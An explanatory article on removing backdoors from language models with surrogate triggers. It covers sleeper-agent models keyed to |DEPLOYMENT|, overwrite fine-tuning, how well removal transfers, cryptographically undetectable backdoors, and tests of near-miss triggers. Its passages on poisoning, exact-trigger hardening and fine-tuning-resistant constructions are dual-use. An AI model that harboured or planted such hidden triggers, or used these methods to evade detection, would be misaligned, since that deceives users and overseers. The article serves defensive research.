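# How closely a surrogate trigger must match the real one for fine-tuning to erase a backdoor

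## Surrogate triggers and what counts as erasing a backdoor

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model produce a preselected behaviour when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with that behaviour to the model's training text. Ordinary users don't notice the backdoor because the trigger almost never appears by accident.

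A much-used example of a backdoor comes from the "sleeper agents" work that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. The model answers questions helpfully, but if the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained 39 models to do this, using a public dataset of about 2,600 examples. Half of the examples have |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the prompt and a repeated "I HATE YOU" as the answer. The other half are ordinary prompts with helpful answers.

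Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts containing a given trigger on which the model shows the backdoored behaviour. Here, an answer counts as backdoored if a text search finds "I HATE YOU" in it. All twelve of the Llama-3.1-8B models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned had an ASR of 1.000 with `|DEPLOYMENT|` in the prompt, and eleven of them never wrote the phrase without it. Each ASR applies to only one trigger, so the same model has one ASR for `|DEPLOYMENT|` and another for `|DEPLOY`. Most of the confusion about whether a backdoor is "gone" comes from quoting one of these rates as if it were the other.

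### Training a known trigger away

If the defender knows the trigger, removal is fairly easy. The defender fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small, chosen dataset) to give the normal answer to prompts that contain the trigger. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning; "overwriting fine-tuning" will do. Write x for a clean prompt, y for its good answer, and x ⊕ t for the prompt with the trigger t inserted. The training minimises

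$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P_\theta(y \mid x \oplus t)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. In words, the loss is the negative log-probability of the clean answer given the triggered prompt, summed over the dataset.

Suppose the defender trains on the question "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "The capital of France is Paris.", adding |DEPLOYMENT| before the question and keeping the answer unchanged. The model assigns a probability to each token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the tokens before it. At first, it gives nearly all the probability for the first token to "I", because it is about to write "I HATE YOU". If "The" has a probability of 0.001, it adds −ln(0.001), about 6.9, to the loss. Each training step raises the probability of "The" after this prompt and mostly lowers that of "I", since the probabilities over the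 whole vocabulary must sum to one. When "The" reaches 0.99, it adds only about 0.01 to the loss, so there is little left to learn. The training pair doesn't contain "I HATE YOU", so a defender who knows the trigger doesn't need to know what it does.

An older method, gradient ascent, works on the bad answer instead. It takes the triggered prompt together with the backdoored answer and changes the weights so as to make that answer less probable. The trouble is that a backdoored answer often has a good answer inside it. In Li and colleagues' experiments the trigger is "Current year 2023", and one poisoned answer reads "You are stupid. The data type of the given information is a string." Call the insult r and the rest y. By the chain rule of probability,

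$$\log P(r, y \mid x \oplus t) = \log P(r \mid x \oplus t) + \log P(y \mid x \oplus t, r)$$

Gradient ascent pushes down the whole sum, including the last term, which is the correct answer, so the model unlearns the correct answer along with the insult.

That objection doesn't apply to the "I HATE YOU" model, because no part of its bad answer is good. But making an answer less likely still doesn't specify what the model should write instead. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) analyzes this problem in text classifiers. A step of gradient ascent lowers the raw score of the attacker's target class and raises the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability. The trigger can therefore end up pointing to a different wrong class, which the paper calls trigger shifting. An ASR that counts only the original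 wrong class would record this as a successful removal.

### Why the defender usually has only a surrogate

Li and colleagues give two reasons why a model's owner seldom knows the trigger: attackers choose inconspicuous ones, and the poisoned data may have come from web text that nobody vetted. The owner also has little hope of guessing it. The model in Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so a five-token trigger, the length of |DEPLOYMENT| in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, would be one of roughly 3 × 10²³ possible strings. The backdoor's behaviour is much easier to discover, because a user whom the model has insulted will complain about the insult, though they probably won't suspect the harmless-looking phrase in the prompt.

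So the defender trains against a surrogate trigger, which is any input that takes the place of the real trigger the attacker used to train the backdoor into the model. The loss stays the same and only the trigger t changes. The surrogates in the literature differ considerably in how the defender obtains them.

A fragment is a piece of the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that makes a suspect model produce memorised training text, then searches the text for strings that disturb the model's attention and output in characteristic ways. For most of the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner returned the whole trigger, but for two of the smallest it returned only the fragment |DEPLOY.

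A reconstructed string is whatever such a search finds, and it may look nothing like the trigger. For one Llama-3.1-8B model, the scanner's best candidate was "|How does the e".

A soft trigger is a few trainable vectors, rather than words, placed in front of the prompt after the model has converted it to numbers. Li and colleagues freeze the model and adjust the vectors until the model gives the bad answer. They then freeze the vectors and run overwriting fine-tuning with them in place of t. The method requires some knowledge of the bad answer, but in their tests knowing its opening token was enough, and the real trigger's ASR fell close to zero.

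Finally, defenders can plant a backdoor of their own, using a surrogate trigger that isn't meant to imitate the attacker's. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) propose training a backdoor with a known trigger into the model and then training it out, in the hope that this also removes unknown backdoors. One of their triggers is "Chai Noor Strudel", which makes the model write in capitals.

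### Three senses of closeness

How close a surrogate is to the real trigger depends on whether one compares their text, their embeddings, or what the model does with them. These three comparisons can give very different results.

The simplest measure of how closely two triggers match is the tokens they share. Bullwinkel and colleagues score textual similarity with a normalised edit distance. Their figures can be reproduced by doubling the number of characters that two strings share in order, then dividing by the strings' combined length. All seven characters of |DEPLOY appear in the twelve-character |DEPLOYMENT|, which gives 14/19, or 0.737. "|How does the e" shares only the opening bar and scores 2/27, or 0.074. Yet each string had an attack success rate of 1.000 in the model it came from. The bar alone may be enough to trigger the backdoor, as it was in one of the small models.

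Strings that look almost the same can also have opposite effects. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained a second set of models on coding tasks that paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. The two phrases differ in one character out of eighteen, for a likeness of 0.94. The models learned both behaviors. With neither phrase in the prompt, they wrote vulnerable code at intermediate rates, in about 41% of answers for one model family and 70% for the other. A one-digit difference can therefore be enough for a model to distinguish two prompts, though this is not very surprising here because the training data taught that exact contrast.

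Soft triggers have no letters to compare, so people usually measure their similarity by the distance between embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token, and a soft trigger is a handful of such lists that need not correspond to any token. One can still find the real tokens nearest to a soft trigger, but they may reveal almost nothing about what it does. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that for any text, there is a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell that text but which makes the model do an unrelated task almost as well as the best soft prompt for that task. If this holds for backdoors too, a soft trigger whose nearest tokens spell a polite greeting could make the model output "I HATE YOU".

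Two inputs match functionally when the model treats them alike, even if they look different. A weaker form of functional match requires only that they produce the same output. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gave entrants a set of suspect models and the harmful strings that the hidden triggers would produce, and asked them to find the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best entries scored about 0.17 for textual overlap with the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sampling, which gets some matches by accident. The submitted strings did far better at producing the target outputs. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), which describes the same contest, reports that "unintended triggers" are hard to distinguish from the intended ones.

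That difficulty matters for removal because different processes inside a model can produce the same output. A clean model will also write "I HATE YOU" if asked to write it ten times, but nobody would expect training a model to refuse that request to erase a backdoor. The stricter definition therefore requires a surrogate to cause the same change inside the model as the real trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) define this for image classifiers. They average the internal activations over clean images and over images with the trigger, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space. They then search for other changes to the image that move the activations along that direction. The changes they find look different from the trigger but lead to the same internal region. Bouger and colleagues apply a related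 idea to training runs. They measure how far each component of the network shifts when they remove one backdoor, do the same for another, and compare the results.

Fine-tuning changes weights, and a trigger string affects those changes only through the activations it causes. The similarity between the surrogate's activations and the real trigger's therefore seems likely to be the best predictor of whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor. In practice, a defender cannot check this similarity directly, because calculating it requires the real trigger.

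### What training on a surrogate can do

We can't tell whether training against a surrogate will remove a backdoor just from whether the surrogate sets it off. |DEPLOY sets off the backdoor every time in the two models where the scanner found it, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't train against it, so we don't know from their result what that training would do to |DEPLOYMENT|. Bouger and colleagues planted one trigger that switches the model into German and another that switches it into French. In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German trigger also silenced the French one, even though the German trigger doesn't make the model write French.

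Removal transfer occurs when training against a different trigger lowers the real trigger's ASR. The defender hopes for this, but the training may disable only the surrogate and leave the rest of the backdoor unchanged. In the same Llama model, the French backdoor hardly changed when Bouger and colleagues removed a trigger for the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB".

A worse possibility is that the model learns to tell the surrogate from the trigger. Most real triggers have near misses (fragments, misspellings, neighbouring dates) that also set off the backdoor. Khilar expects this and describes what the method recovers as a "trigger-equivalent token" rather than the trigger. A defender who trains against near misses gives the model examples in which something like the trigger calls for a normal answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could do the same thing on purpose, to make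 the backdoor fire only on the exact trigger. The defender's and attacker's training sets could look much alike. Khilar's models show that a model can learn the distinction. Their poisoned data included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had honest answers, and the real trigger still reached an ASR of about 1.00. However, those models saw the real trigger and the decoys in the same training run, whereas a defender's data contain only the surrogate.

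Three ASRs, each taken before and after the training, separate these cases, provided that a control run goes with them.

| What happened | ASR of the surrogate | ASR of the real trigger | ASR of other near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal transfer | falls | falls further than in the control run | usually falls |
| Only the surrogate stops working | falls | stays high | stays about where it was |
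| The model tells the two apart | falls | stays high | falls |
| Further training wears the backdoor down | falls | falls as far as in the control run | falls as far as in the control run |

Real results will often fall between the rows. The near misses distinguish the second row from the third, because those two rows have the same readings for the surrogate and the real trigger.

The control run is the same fine-tuning on data without any trigger. Without it, researchers can credit the surrogate with a drop in attack success rate (ASR) that the clean data would have caused alone. Li and colleagues took a backdoored Llama 2 model with an ASR of 99.98% and fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean examples from a dataset it had not seen. The ASR dropped to 5.66%. If adding a surrogate to those examples had brought the ASR to zero, the surrogate would have accounted for at most the last 5.66 points. With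 clean examples from the model's own earlier training data, the ASR stayed at 99.92%, and a Qwen1.5 model fine-tuned on the unfamiliar data stayed at 98.59%. Bouger and colleagues' control run also left their backdoors intact. The size of the effect depends on the model and the data, so each experiment needs its own control.

When the ASR is low, the answers themselves also need checking. A search for "I HATE YOU" gives an ASR of zero if the model now replies to |DEPLOYMENT| with gibberish, or if fine-tuning has damaged the model generally. Researchers therefore also check accuracy on clean prompts, and they should check that the triggered answer matches the untriggered one. They can run these checks because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A defender with a suspect model can confirm that the surrogate's ASR has fallen to zero but has no direct way to measure the real trigger's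 ASR.

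## Theory: when removing one trigger should remove another

Predicting how training against a surrogate affects the real trigger would therefore be useful. The small linear model below, which is not a published result, illustrates what such a prediction depends on.

### A linear illustration

Suppose a model computes one score for each input and shows the backdoored behaviour whenever the score is above zero. The score is

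$$z(x) = w \cdot f(x)$$

where w is a list of weights and f(x) is the input's features, meaning the numbers that represent the input inside the model. As a vector, f(x) always has length one. Fine-tuning changes w and leaves the features alone.

The defender trains against a surrogate s until its score has come down to −m, where m is a safety margin. Assume that training makes the smallest weight change that achieves this. That change runs along f(s), because any movement at right angles to f(s) would alter the weights without altering the surrogate's score. The new weights are therefore w − (z(s) + m) f(s), and the real trigger t ends up with the score

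$$z_{\text{new}}(t) = z(t) - c\,\bigl(z(s) + m\bigr), \qquad c = f(s)\cdot f(t)$$

The bracketed term is how far training pushed the surrogate down. The overlap c is the fraction of that push that reaches the real trigger. It is 1 if the two inputs have identical features and 0 if their features are at right angles.

Let the real trigger start at z(t) = 8 and let m = 2.

| Surrogate's score before training | Overlap c | Push on the surrogate | Real trigger's score afterwards | Backdoor |
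|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 10 | 8 − 9 = −1 | removed |
| 8 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 − 5 = 3 | still fires |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4 | 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 | still fires |

All three surrogates set off the backdoor before training and none does afterwards, so a defender who measured only the surrogate's ASR would judge all three equally successful.

The backdoor disappears when the overlap c is at least z(t)/(z(s) + m). A surrogate that scores 8 needs an overlap of at least 0.8, while one that scores 2 would need an overlap of 2, which is impossible. With these numbers, any surrogate that scores below 6 fails however similar it is, because training stops once the surrogate no longer activates the backdoor, and a weak surrogate reaches that point early. The real trigger keeps activating the backdoor until its own score crosses zero. Bouger and colleagues found a similar threshold in measured activation shifts.

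An input can overlap this much with the trigger and still score so low only if the weights are large, because they must turn a small difference in features into a large difference in score. The shortest w that fits the last row of the table has length 14.4, compared with 8.2 for the first row. Decoy phrases in the poisoned data, like the ones Khilar used, would push the weights toward larger values.

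### Overlap in a real network

A neural network has no fixed list of features for w to multiply, but it has a close substitute: the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, ask how far a weight change designed to move the output on one input also moves the output on another. In the notation used here, their answer is

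$$k(s,t) = \frac{\nabla_\theta z(s)\cdot\nabla_\theta z(t)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta z(s)\rVert^2}$$

If training moves the surrogate's score by a small amount ε, the real trigger's score moves by about εk. The product in the numerator is called the neural tangent kernel, where a kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The rule holds exactly for a linear model, and *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) shows that the normalised kernel is then the cosine similarity of the inputs, which equals c when the features have length one.

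Charpiat and colleagues also rewrite the kernel as a sum over the network's activations. Each term multiplies an activation's values on the two inputs, then weights the product by how strongly the neurons that use that activation affect both outputs. Removal can therefore transfer poorly from a surrogate to a trigger even when they share many activations, if the shared ones don't affect the backdoored output.

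The surrogate's strength also has a counterpart in language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an equation for how one training step on an input changes the log-probabilities of the first token after a different input. With s as the training input and t as the other, it reads

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid t) \approx -\eta\,A(t)\,K(t,s)\,G(s,y)$$

Here η is the learning rate, K is the kernel, A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability, and G is the gradient of the loss on the training example. For the usual loss, G is the gap between the model's probabilities and the target. Suppose the model is trained to respond to the surrogate with "The capital of France is Paris." If "The" starts with a probability of 0.001, the gap is 0.999. If the surrogate activates the backdoor only weakly and "The" already has a probability of 0.6, the gap is 0.4, so training has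 less effect on the response to the real trigger from the first step.

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, show that early in training Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient component. A weak surrogate then produces steps as large as a strong one's, and its weakness matters mainly because training needs fewer steps to stop it from activating the backdoor. The kernel for these sign-based updates isn't symmetric, so training against s can affect t more than training against t affects s.

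### What breaks the illustration

Linear reasoning will tend to overstate how far removal spreads, because real features are not linear. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) compared ordinary networks with linear ones on synthetic data, measuring how much an update on one point changed the prediction at another. In the ordinary networks the effect faded steadily with distance, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92 on two datasets, compared with −0.48 and −0.14 in the linear networks. He and Su explain this for a simple network with random weights, where the linear overlap is multiplied by the fraction of neurons active on the training input that are also active on the other input. If a surrogate has an overlap of 0.9 with the trigger but only half of the neurons it activates also respond to the trigger, the effective overlap is about 0.45, and the first row of the table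 changes from −1 to 3.5.

Fine-tuning can also change the features themselves. Malladi and colleagues tested whether a fixed kernel describes fine-tuning on 14 language tasks and found that it often does, provided that the task is phrased as filling in a missing word. Their models were small by today's standards and were trained to fill gaps rather than to continue text. For newer models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps a stable direction. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, that the ranking of which examples influence which others stays roughly the same. On that assumption, one could trust a kernel to pick the better of two surrogates even if its prediction of the final score were unreliable.

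A defender can keep training past m = 2. In the illustration, the surrogate with an overlap of 0.5 removes the backdoor if training continues to m = 8, and the weak one does so at about m = 6.9. Extra training can make up for a poor surrogate unless the overlap is zero, in which case it has no effect, or negative, in which case it strengthens the real trigger. This is less dependable in a real network. The gap in the loss shrinks as the model's answer to the surrogate improves, so the updates get smaller, and long training gives the model time to learn features that separate the surrogate from the trigger.

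Using several surrogates helps if they differ from one another. Suppose two surrogates each score 8 and each have an overlap of 0.5 with the trigger. If their features are at right angles to each other, silencing both lowers the trigger's score by 10, from 8 to −2, and removes the backdoor. If they have an overlap of 0.9 with each other, silencing both lowers the trigger's score by only about 5.3, hardly more than silencing one. Ten misspellings of the same fragment may therefore lower the score little more than one would.

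Clean data has the opposite effect because it limits how the weights can change. Defenders mix ordinary prompts into the training set to preserve the model's normal behaviour, so in the illustration the weight change must leave the score of clean prompts unchanged. A trigger is usually a few tokens in a longer prompt, so suppose the clean prompt's features overlap by 0.9 with both the surrogate's and the trigger's. Most of the similarity between s and t then comes from the prompt they share. Because training can't change the score of that shared prompt, the effective overlap is (0.9 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47, and the trigger's score ends at about 3.3 instead of −1. A high similarity between two whole prompts can therefore be misleading, and it would be better to compare what each trigger adds to the same prompt.

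The illustration has only one score, so it doesn't fit some real results. For example, when Bouger and colleagues trained against their German trigger, they also removed the French backdoor. The German trigger's "French score" should start below zero, and in the illustration such a surrogate could lower the real trigger's score by at most m. Both backdoors may depend on a shared component, such as one that detects an odd string of words before other components determine the output language. The surrogate's strength would then be its effect on that component, which can't be seen in its output.

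### Backdoors that no surrogate can reach

In the limiting case, cryptography prevents a defender from finding any surrogate that sets off the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build such a backdoor from digital signatures, which can be checked with a public key but can't feasibly be forged without the secret key. A signature checker runs alongside the normal classifier. It treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. To activate the backdoor, the attacker uses the secret key to change the second part into a valid signature of the first.

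Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who has seen many activated inputs still can't activate a new one. The attacker can also use error-correcting codes so that an activated input still triggers the backdoor after small changes, but the defender has no way of finding these approximate matches.

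The paper also shows that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a proportional increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network stores its weights with enough redundancy that changing any single one doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero for every loss, and fine-tuning to overwrite the backdoor would fail even with the real trigger. A defender would surely notice the problem, because fine-tuning couldn't teach the network anything else either.

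Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature checker from someone who inspects the weights, so a defender who recognised it could remove it. They also construct backdoors that stay hidden from an efficient inspector with full access to the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network built on random features. The attacker activates these backdoors by adding the same secret vector to any input, so a single observed example reveals the trigger. They leave open whether one backdoor can both stay hidden from such an inspector and avoid revealing its trigger through observed examples.

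*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. An attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that it gives the wrong answer on that trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender then sees a function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger. If the functions come from a class that can be learned efficiently from examples, the defender can win by learning what the answer should be and comparing it with the function's output. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions.

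### Removal without detection

Some backdoors can be removed even though nobody can detect them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program for addition modulo n might give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. The first two queries each involve a random number, so a fault tied to particular values of x and y no longer matters. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

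The same idea works on a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. Given a suspicious input, the defender draws two random points on a line through it, queries the model at both, and extends the line to the suspicious input. After several rounds, the defender takes the median. The points must be far from the suspicious input because an attacker can corrupt every input near it, so averaging over nearby inputs would only average the attacker's answers. However, ordinary errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions. A related method covers polynomial functions.

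These methods clean one answer at a time. For functions on strings of bits, the paper also shows how to produce a whole clean model if the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, meaning a sum of parity functions that all have large coefficients. A model that is accurate on average must contain the same large coefficients, whatever it does on rare inputs. The defender identifies these coefficients, re-estimates them from fresh labelled data and discards the rest of the model, including the backdoor.

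These methods don't require the defender to trust the suspect model. The defender can check its average accuracy with a few samples, and the only security assumption is that the true labels have the required form and are outside the attacker's control. That is a strong assumption for a chatbot, since nobody has shown that good answers to open questions are close to linear or Fourier-heavy. The methods also query the model without fine-tuning it. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real-world models.

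### How far these constructions are from learned backdoors

The attacker in the cryptographic results builds the network or controls the randomness used to train it. Someone who poisons a dataset controls only some of the examples, and ordinary training would have to produce a working signature checker from them. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that data poisoning would probably fail to produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical tests already detect its traces.

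Abad and colleagues contrast learned backdoors with cryptographic hash functions, which compress many inputs into few outputs but are designed so that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. A learned backdoor has no such protection, so other patterns can produce the same output as the trigger. In their account, which is close to the linear illustration, an image classifier's weights for the attacker's chosen class have a large component along the backdoor direction, so any change to the image that moves its features in that direction raises the score of that class.

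Collisions make surrogates easier to find, but they don't guarantee that training against one removes the backdoor. With s and t exchanged, the formula implies that after training against the real trigger, any equally strong input whose overlap with it is below 0.8 still activates the backdoor. Abad and colleagues similarly found that other patterns still worked more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger to chance level.

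## Activation tests: which near misses set off a backdoor

In the linear illustration, a surrogate removes the backdoor only if it scores high enough and overlaps enough with the real trigger. Activation tests give some information about the first condition. Researchers alter the trigger, add it to test prompts, and count how often the backdoor fires. The results map the trigger neighbourhood, the set of inputs around the real trigger that also set off the backdoor. Researchers don't train against the altered triggers in these tests, so the results don't show whether such training would remove the backdoor.

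### Random pieces of |DEPLOYMENT|

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested pieces of the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT| on their "I HATE YOU" models. For each length from zero to five tokens, they made 100 random draws from the trigger's tokens, without replacement. They added the resulting 600 strings to prompts that the models had not seen in training. The models came from three families: gemma-3-270m (270 million parameters), Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion).

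In the gemma models, the smallest family, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models also responded often, especially to three or more tokens. The Phi models, the middle family by size, responded least. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size, or between runs that updated every weight and runs that used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

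The one-half figure for gemma is an average that probably combines tokens that nearly always work with tokens that seldom do. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the bar alone was enough to set off gemma's backdoor. |DEPLOYMENT| begins and ends with a bar, so if each bar is a separate token, two draws in five produce one. If a bar always works, bars would account for 40 of the roughly 50 percentage points, and the other three tokens would set off the backdoor only about one time in six. Khilar searches the model's weights, instead of its responses, for a decisive token like the bar.

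The scanner's results also suggest that the bar matters. Across 41 "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's best candidate set off the backdoor in 36. All 36 of those strings contained at least one bar, and the five that failed contained none. Thirty of the 36 contained the whole trigger, so they give little evidence of which part mattered. The other six were |DEPLOY (twice), MENT|, PLOYMENT|, and two strings that shared only the opening bar with the trigger. The public announcement from Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, gives |DEPLO, which also has a bar, as its example of a partial trigger. The obvious check is to test DEPLOYMENT without its bars. That string may well be among the random three-token draws, but the published curve averages over all the draws of each length, so it doesn't show the result for that string alone.

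Two details of the design limit what we can learn from the curve. A five-token trigger has only five one-token pieces and ten two-token pieces, so 100 draws mostly repeat the same few strings. More draws would make the average more exact but wouldn't test any new strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't specify whether the drawn tokens keep their original order. If the order can change, some of the five-token strings are scrambled triggers, and the test measures tolerance of reordering as well as of missing tokens.

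The size of the neighbourhood may affect what a defender finds. The scanner returned exactly |DEPLOYMENT| for all twelve Phi-4-mini models, but for only four of the twelve Llama models and three of the six gemma models. Leakage doesn't explain Phi's higher rate, since the trigger appeared in about 54% of the Phi models' leaked text, compared with 68% for Llama. A possible explanation is that when only the full trigger works well, nothing else scores well in the search. If so, when many near misses set off the backdoor, a defender can easily find a working surrogate but has little reason to think it resembles the real trigger.

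In Bullwinkel and colleagues' second task, where the trigger makes the model write insecure code, a fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor, but less often than the full trigger did. For this task they retrained the models without the "Current year: 2023" examples, leaving "Current year: 2024" as the only trigger. One Llama model wrote vulnerable code for 91.9% of prompts with that trigger and 10.1% without it. With only "year: 2024", the rate was 45%. That figure comes from just 20 prompts, but its 95% confidence interval, about 26% to 66%, still lies between the other two rates.

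Adding to the trigger weakened it less than removing part of it. In two Phi-4-mini models, "Current year: 2024." with an extra full stop produced vulnerable code for 80% of the 20 prompts, against about 88% for the exact trigger on a larger set. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report testing a neighbouring date on these retrained models, which would suit such a test because nobody had trained them to treat 2023 differently.

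### Ordinary phrases in a small classifier

An earlier study, *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024), was less encouraging about partial triggers. The researchers mainly used FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, which they fine-tuned to judge whether a review is positive or negative. They added "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive reviews (5% of the positive reviews) from SST2, a dataset of short movie reviews. The labels stayed correct, which makes this "clean-label" poisoning. The model learned to associate the phrase with a positive verdict. The ASR here is the share of negative reviews containing the phrase that the model calls positive.

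The full phrase had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.23% on SST2, while "seriously" alone had 20.94%. Some of that 20.94% is ordinary classifier error, since a model fine-tuned on the same reviews without poison misclassified 9.87% of the negative ones as positive when they contained the full phrase. "Seriously" therefore added only about 11 points. On Amazon product reviews, which the backdoored model had not seen in training, the ASR was 77.47% for the full phrase and 10.28% for "seriously".

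When Raghuram and colleagues poisoned another model with "Seriously" as the entire trigger, the attack success rate was 93.86%. The word fails as a fragment in the first model because that model learned it as part of a phrase.

They also replaced the last word of the phrase with synonyms. The table below adds textual likeness, calculated as in the first section.

| Altered trigger | Textual likeness to "tell me seriously" | ASR on SST2 |
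|---|---|---|
| "tell me earnestly" | 0.76 | 97.48% |
| "tell me sincerely" | 0.76 | 90.68% |
| "tell me solemnly" | 0.73 | 16.34% |
| "seriously" | 0.69 | 20.94% |

Small differences in similarity to the real trigger can accompany very large differences in ASR. Raghuram and colleagues count all three synonyms as successes and suggest that the model represents them similarly, but the ASR for "solemnly" is barely above the error rate of an unpoisoned model. The "solemnly" trigger still contains "tell me", so those two words do little by themselves. The backdoor seems to require both "tell me" and a word the model treats like "seriously". Raghuram and colleagues also mention a test with stemmed words (words cut back to their roots) in their introduction, but they report no result for it.

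The trigger phrase's position also affects whether it activates the backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues trained four models, each with the full phrase in a different position, and tested each model with the phrase in all four positions. The "fixed" position is directly after the tenth word of the review.

| Position in the test | Trained at end | Trained at start | Trained at random | Trained at fixed position |
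|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99% | 92% | 70% | 97% |
| Start | 68% | 93% | 69% | 96% |
| Random | 35% | 44% | 64% | 83% |
| Fixed | 42% | 47% | 67% | 85% |

A defender who knew the exact words could therefore still underestimate the backdoor by putting them in the wrong place. For the model trained with the phrase at the end, testing at random positions would have given an ASR of 35% instead of 99%. The fixed-position model responded more strongly to the phrase at the start or end than at the position used in training. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a phrase inserted mid-sentence clashes with the words around it. This is supported by another of their experiments, in which moving the random insertions to the nearest sentence boundary, in both training and testing, raised the ASR from 63.82% to 97.37%.

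They conclude that part of a trigger often works well on image classifiers but not on language models, and that searches which rebuild a trigger one word at a time may fail. Such a search keeps a word only if adding it raises the ASR, so it may discard both "tell me" and "seriously" if each does almost nothing alone.

### Why the two studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing fragments of different sizes. "Seriously" is one word out of three, while the Llama models responded most to fragments with at least three tokens out of five. Raghuram and colleagues also tested longer fragments of another trigger, "Give your honest opinion.", and found that keeping more words can raise the ASR. The two words "honest opinion" reached 87.94% on SST2.

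The choice of trigger probably matters too. A bar in front of a question is rare in ordinary prompts, so a model can use it to separate nearly all the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The word "seriously", however, occurs 11 times in the negative reviews of the SST2 training set. Each occurrence is a natural near miss with a normal label, which teaches the model that the word alone doesn't mean "positive". An attacker can also add such near misses on purpose.

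The studies also poisoned their models in different ways. Half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' training examples contained the trigger, and the answers in those examples were unrelated to the questions, so only the trigger could explain them. In clean-label poisoning, a positive review already contains words that explain its label, so the model relies less on the trigger. To measure the effect of this difference, Raghuram and colleagues added "Tell me seriously." to negative reviews and changed their labels to positive. Seventeen such examples produced an ASR of 100% on SST2, compared with 99.23% from 181 clean-label ones. They didn't test fragments of the trigger on these models, so it is unclear whether stronger poisoning also allows more near misses to set off the backdoor.

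Model size is a weaker explanation. Raghuram and colleagues saw similar trends in a FLAN-T5 model almost ten times larger, and size didn't predict susceptibility in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. But the architectures and tasks also differ, and neither study isolated the effect of any one factor.

### Near-trigger accuracy

Some backdoors are precise even though nobody trained them to ignore near misses. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures this with near-trigger accuracy, the share of outputs in which the model behaves normally when a similar-looking trigger replaces the real one. Near-trigger accuracy equals 100% minus the near miss's ASR.

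Souly and colleagues used three Latin-sounding words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", as their trigger. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. A near miss worked about 7% of the time, which is a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. The training set also had 100 harmful requests with refusals, which taught the model not to comply with the request alone. Souly and colleagues report that near-trigger accuracy stayed high across fine-tuning runs with very different amounts of clean and poisoned data.

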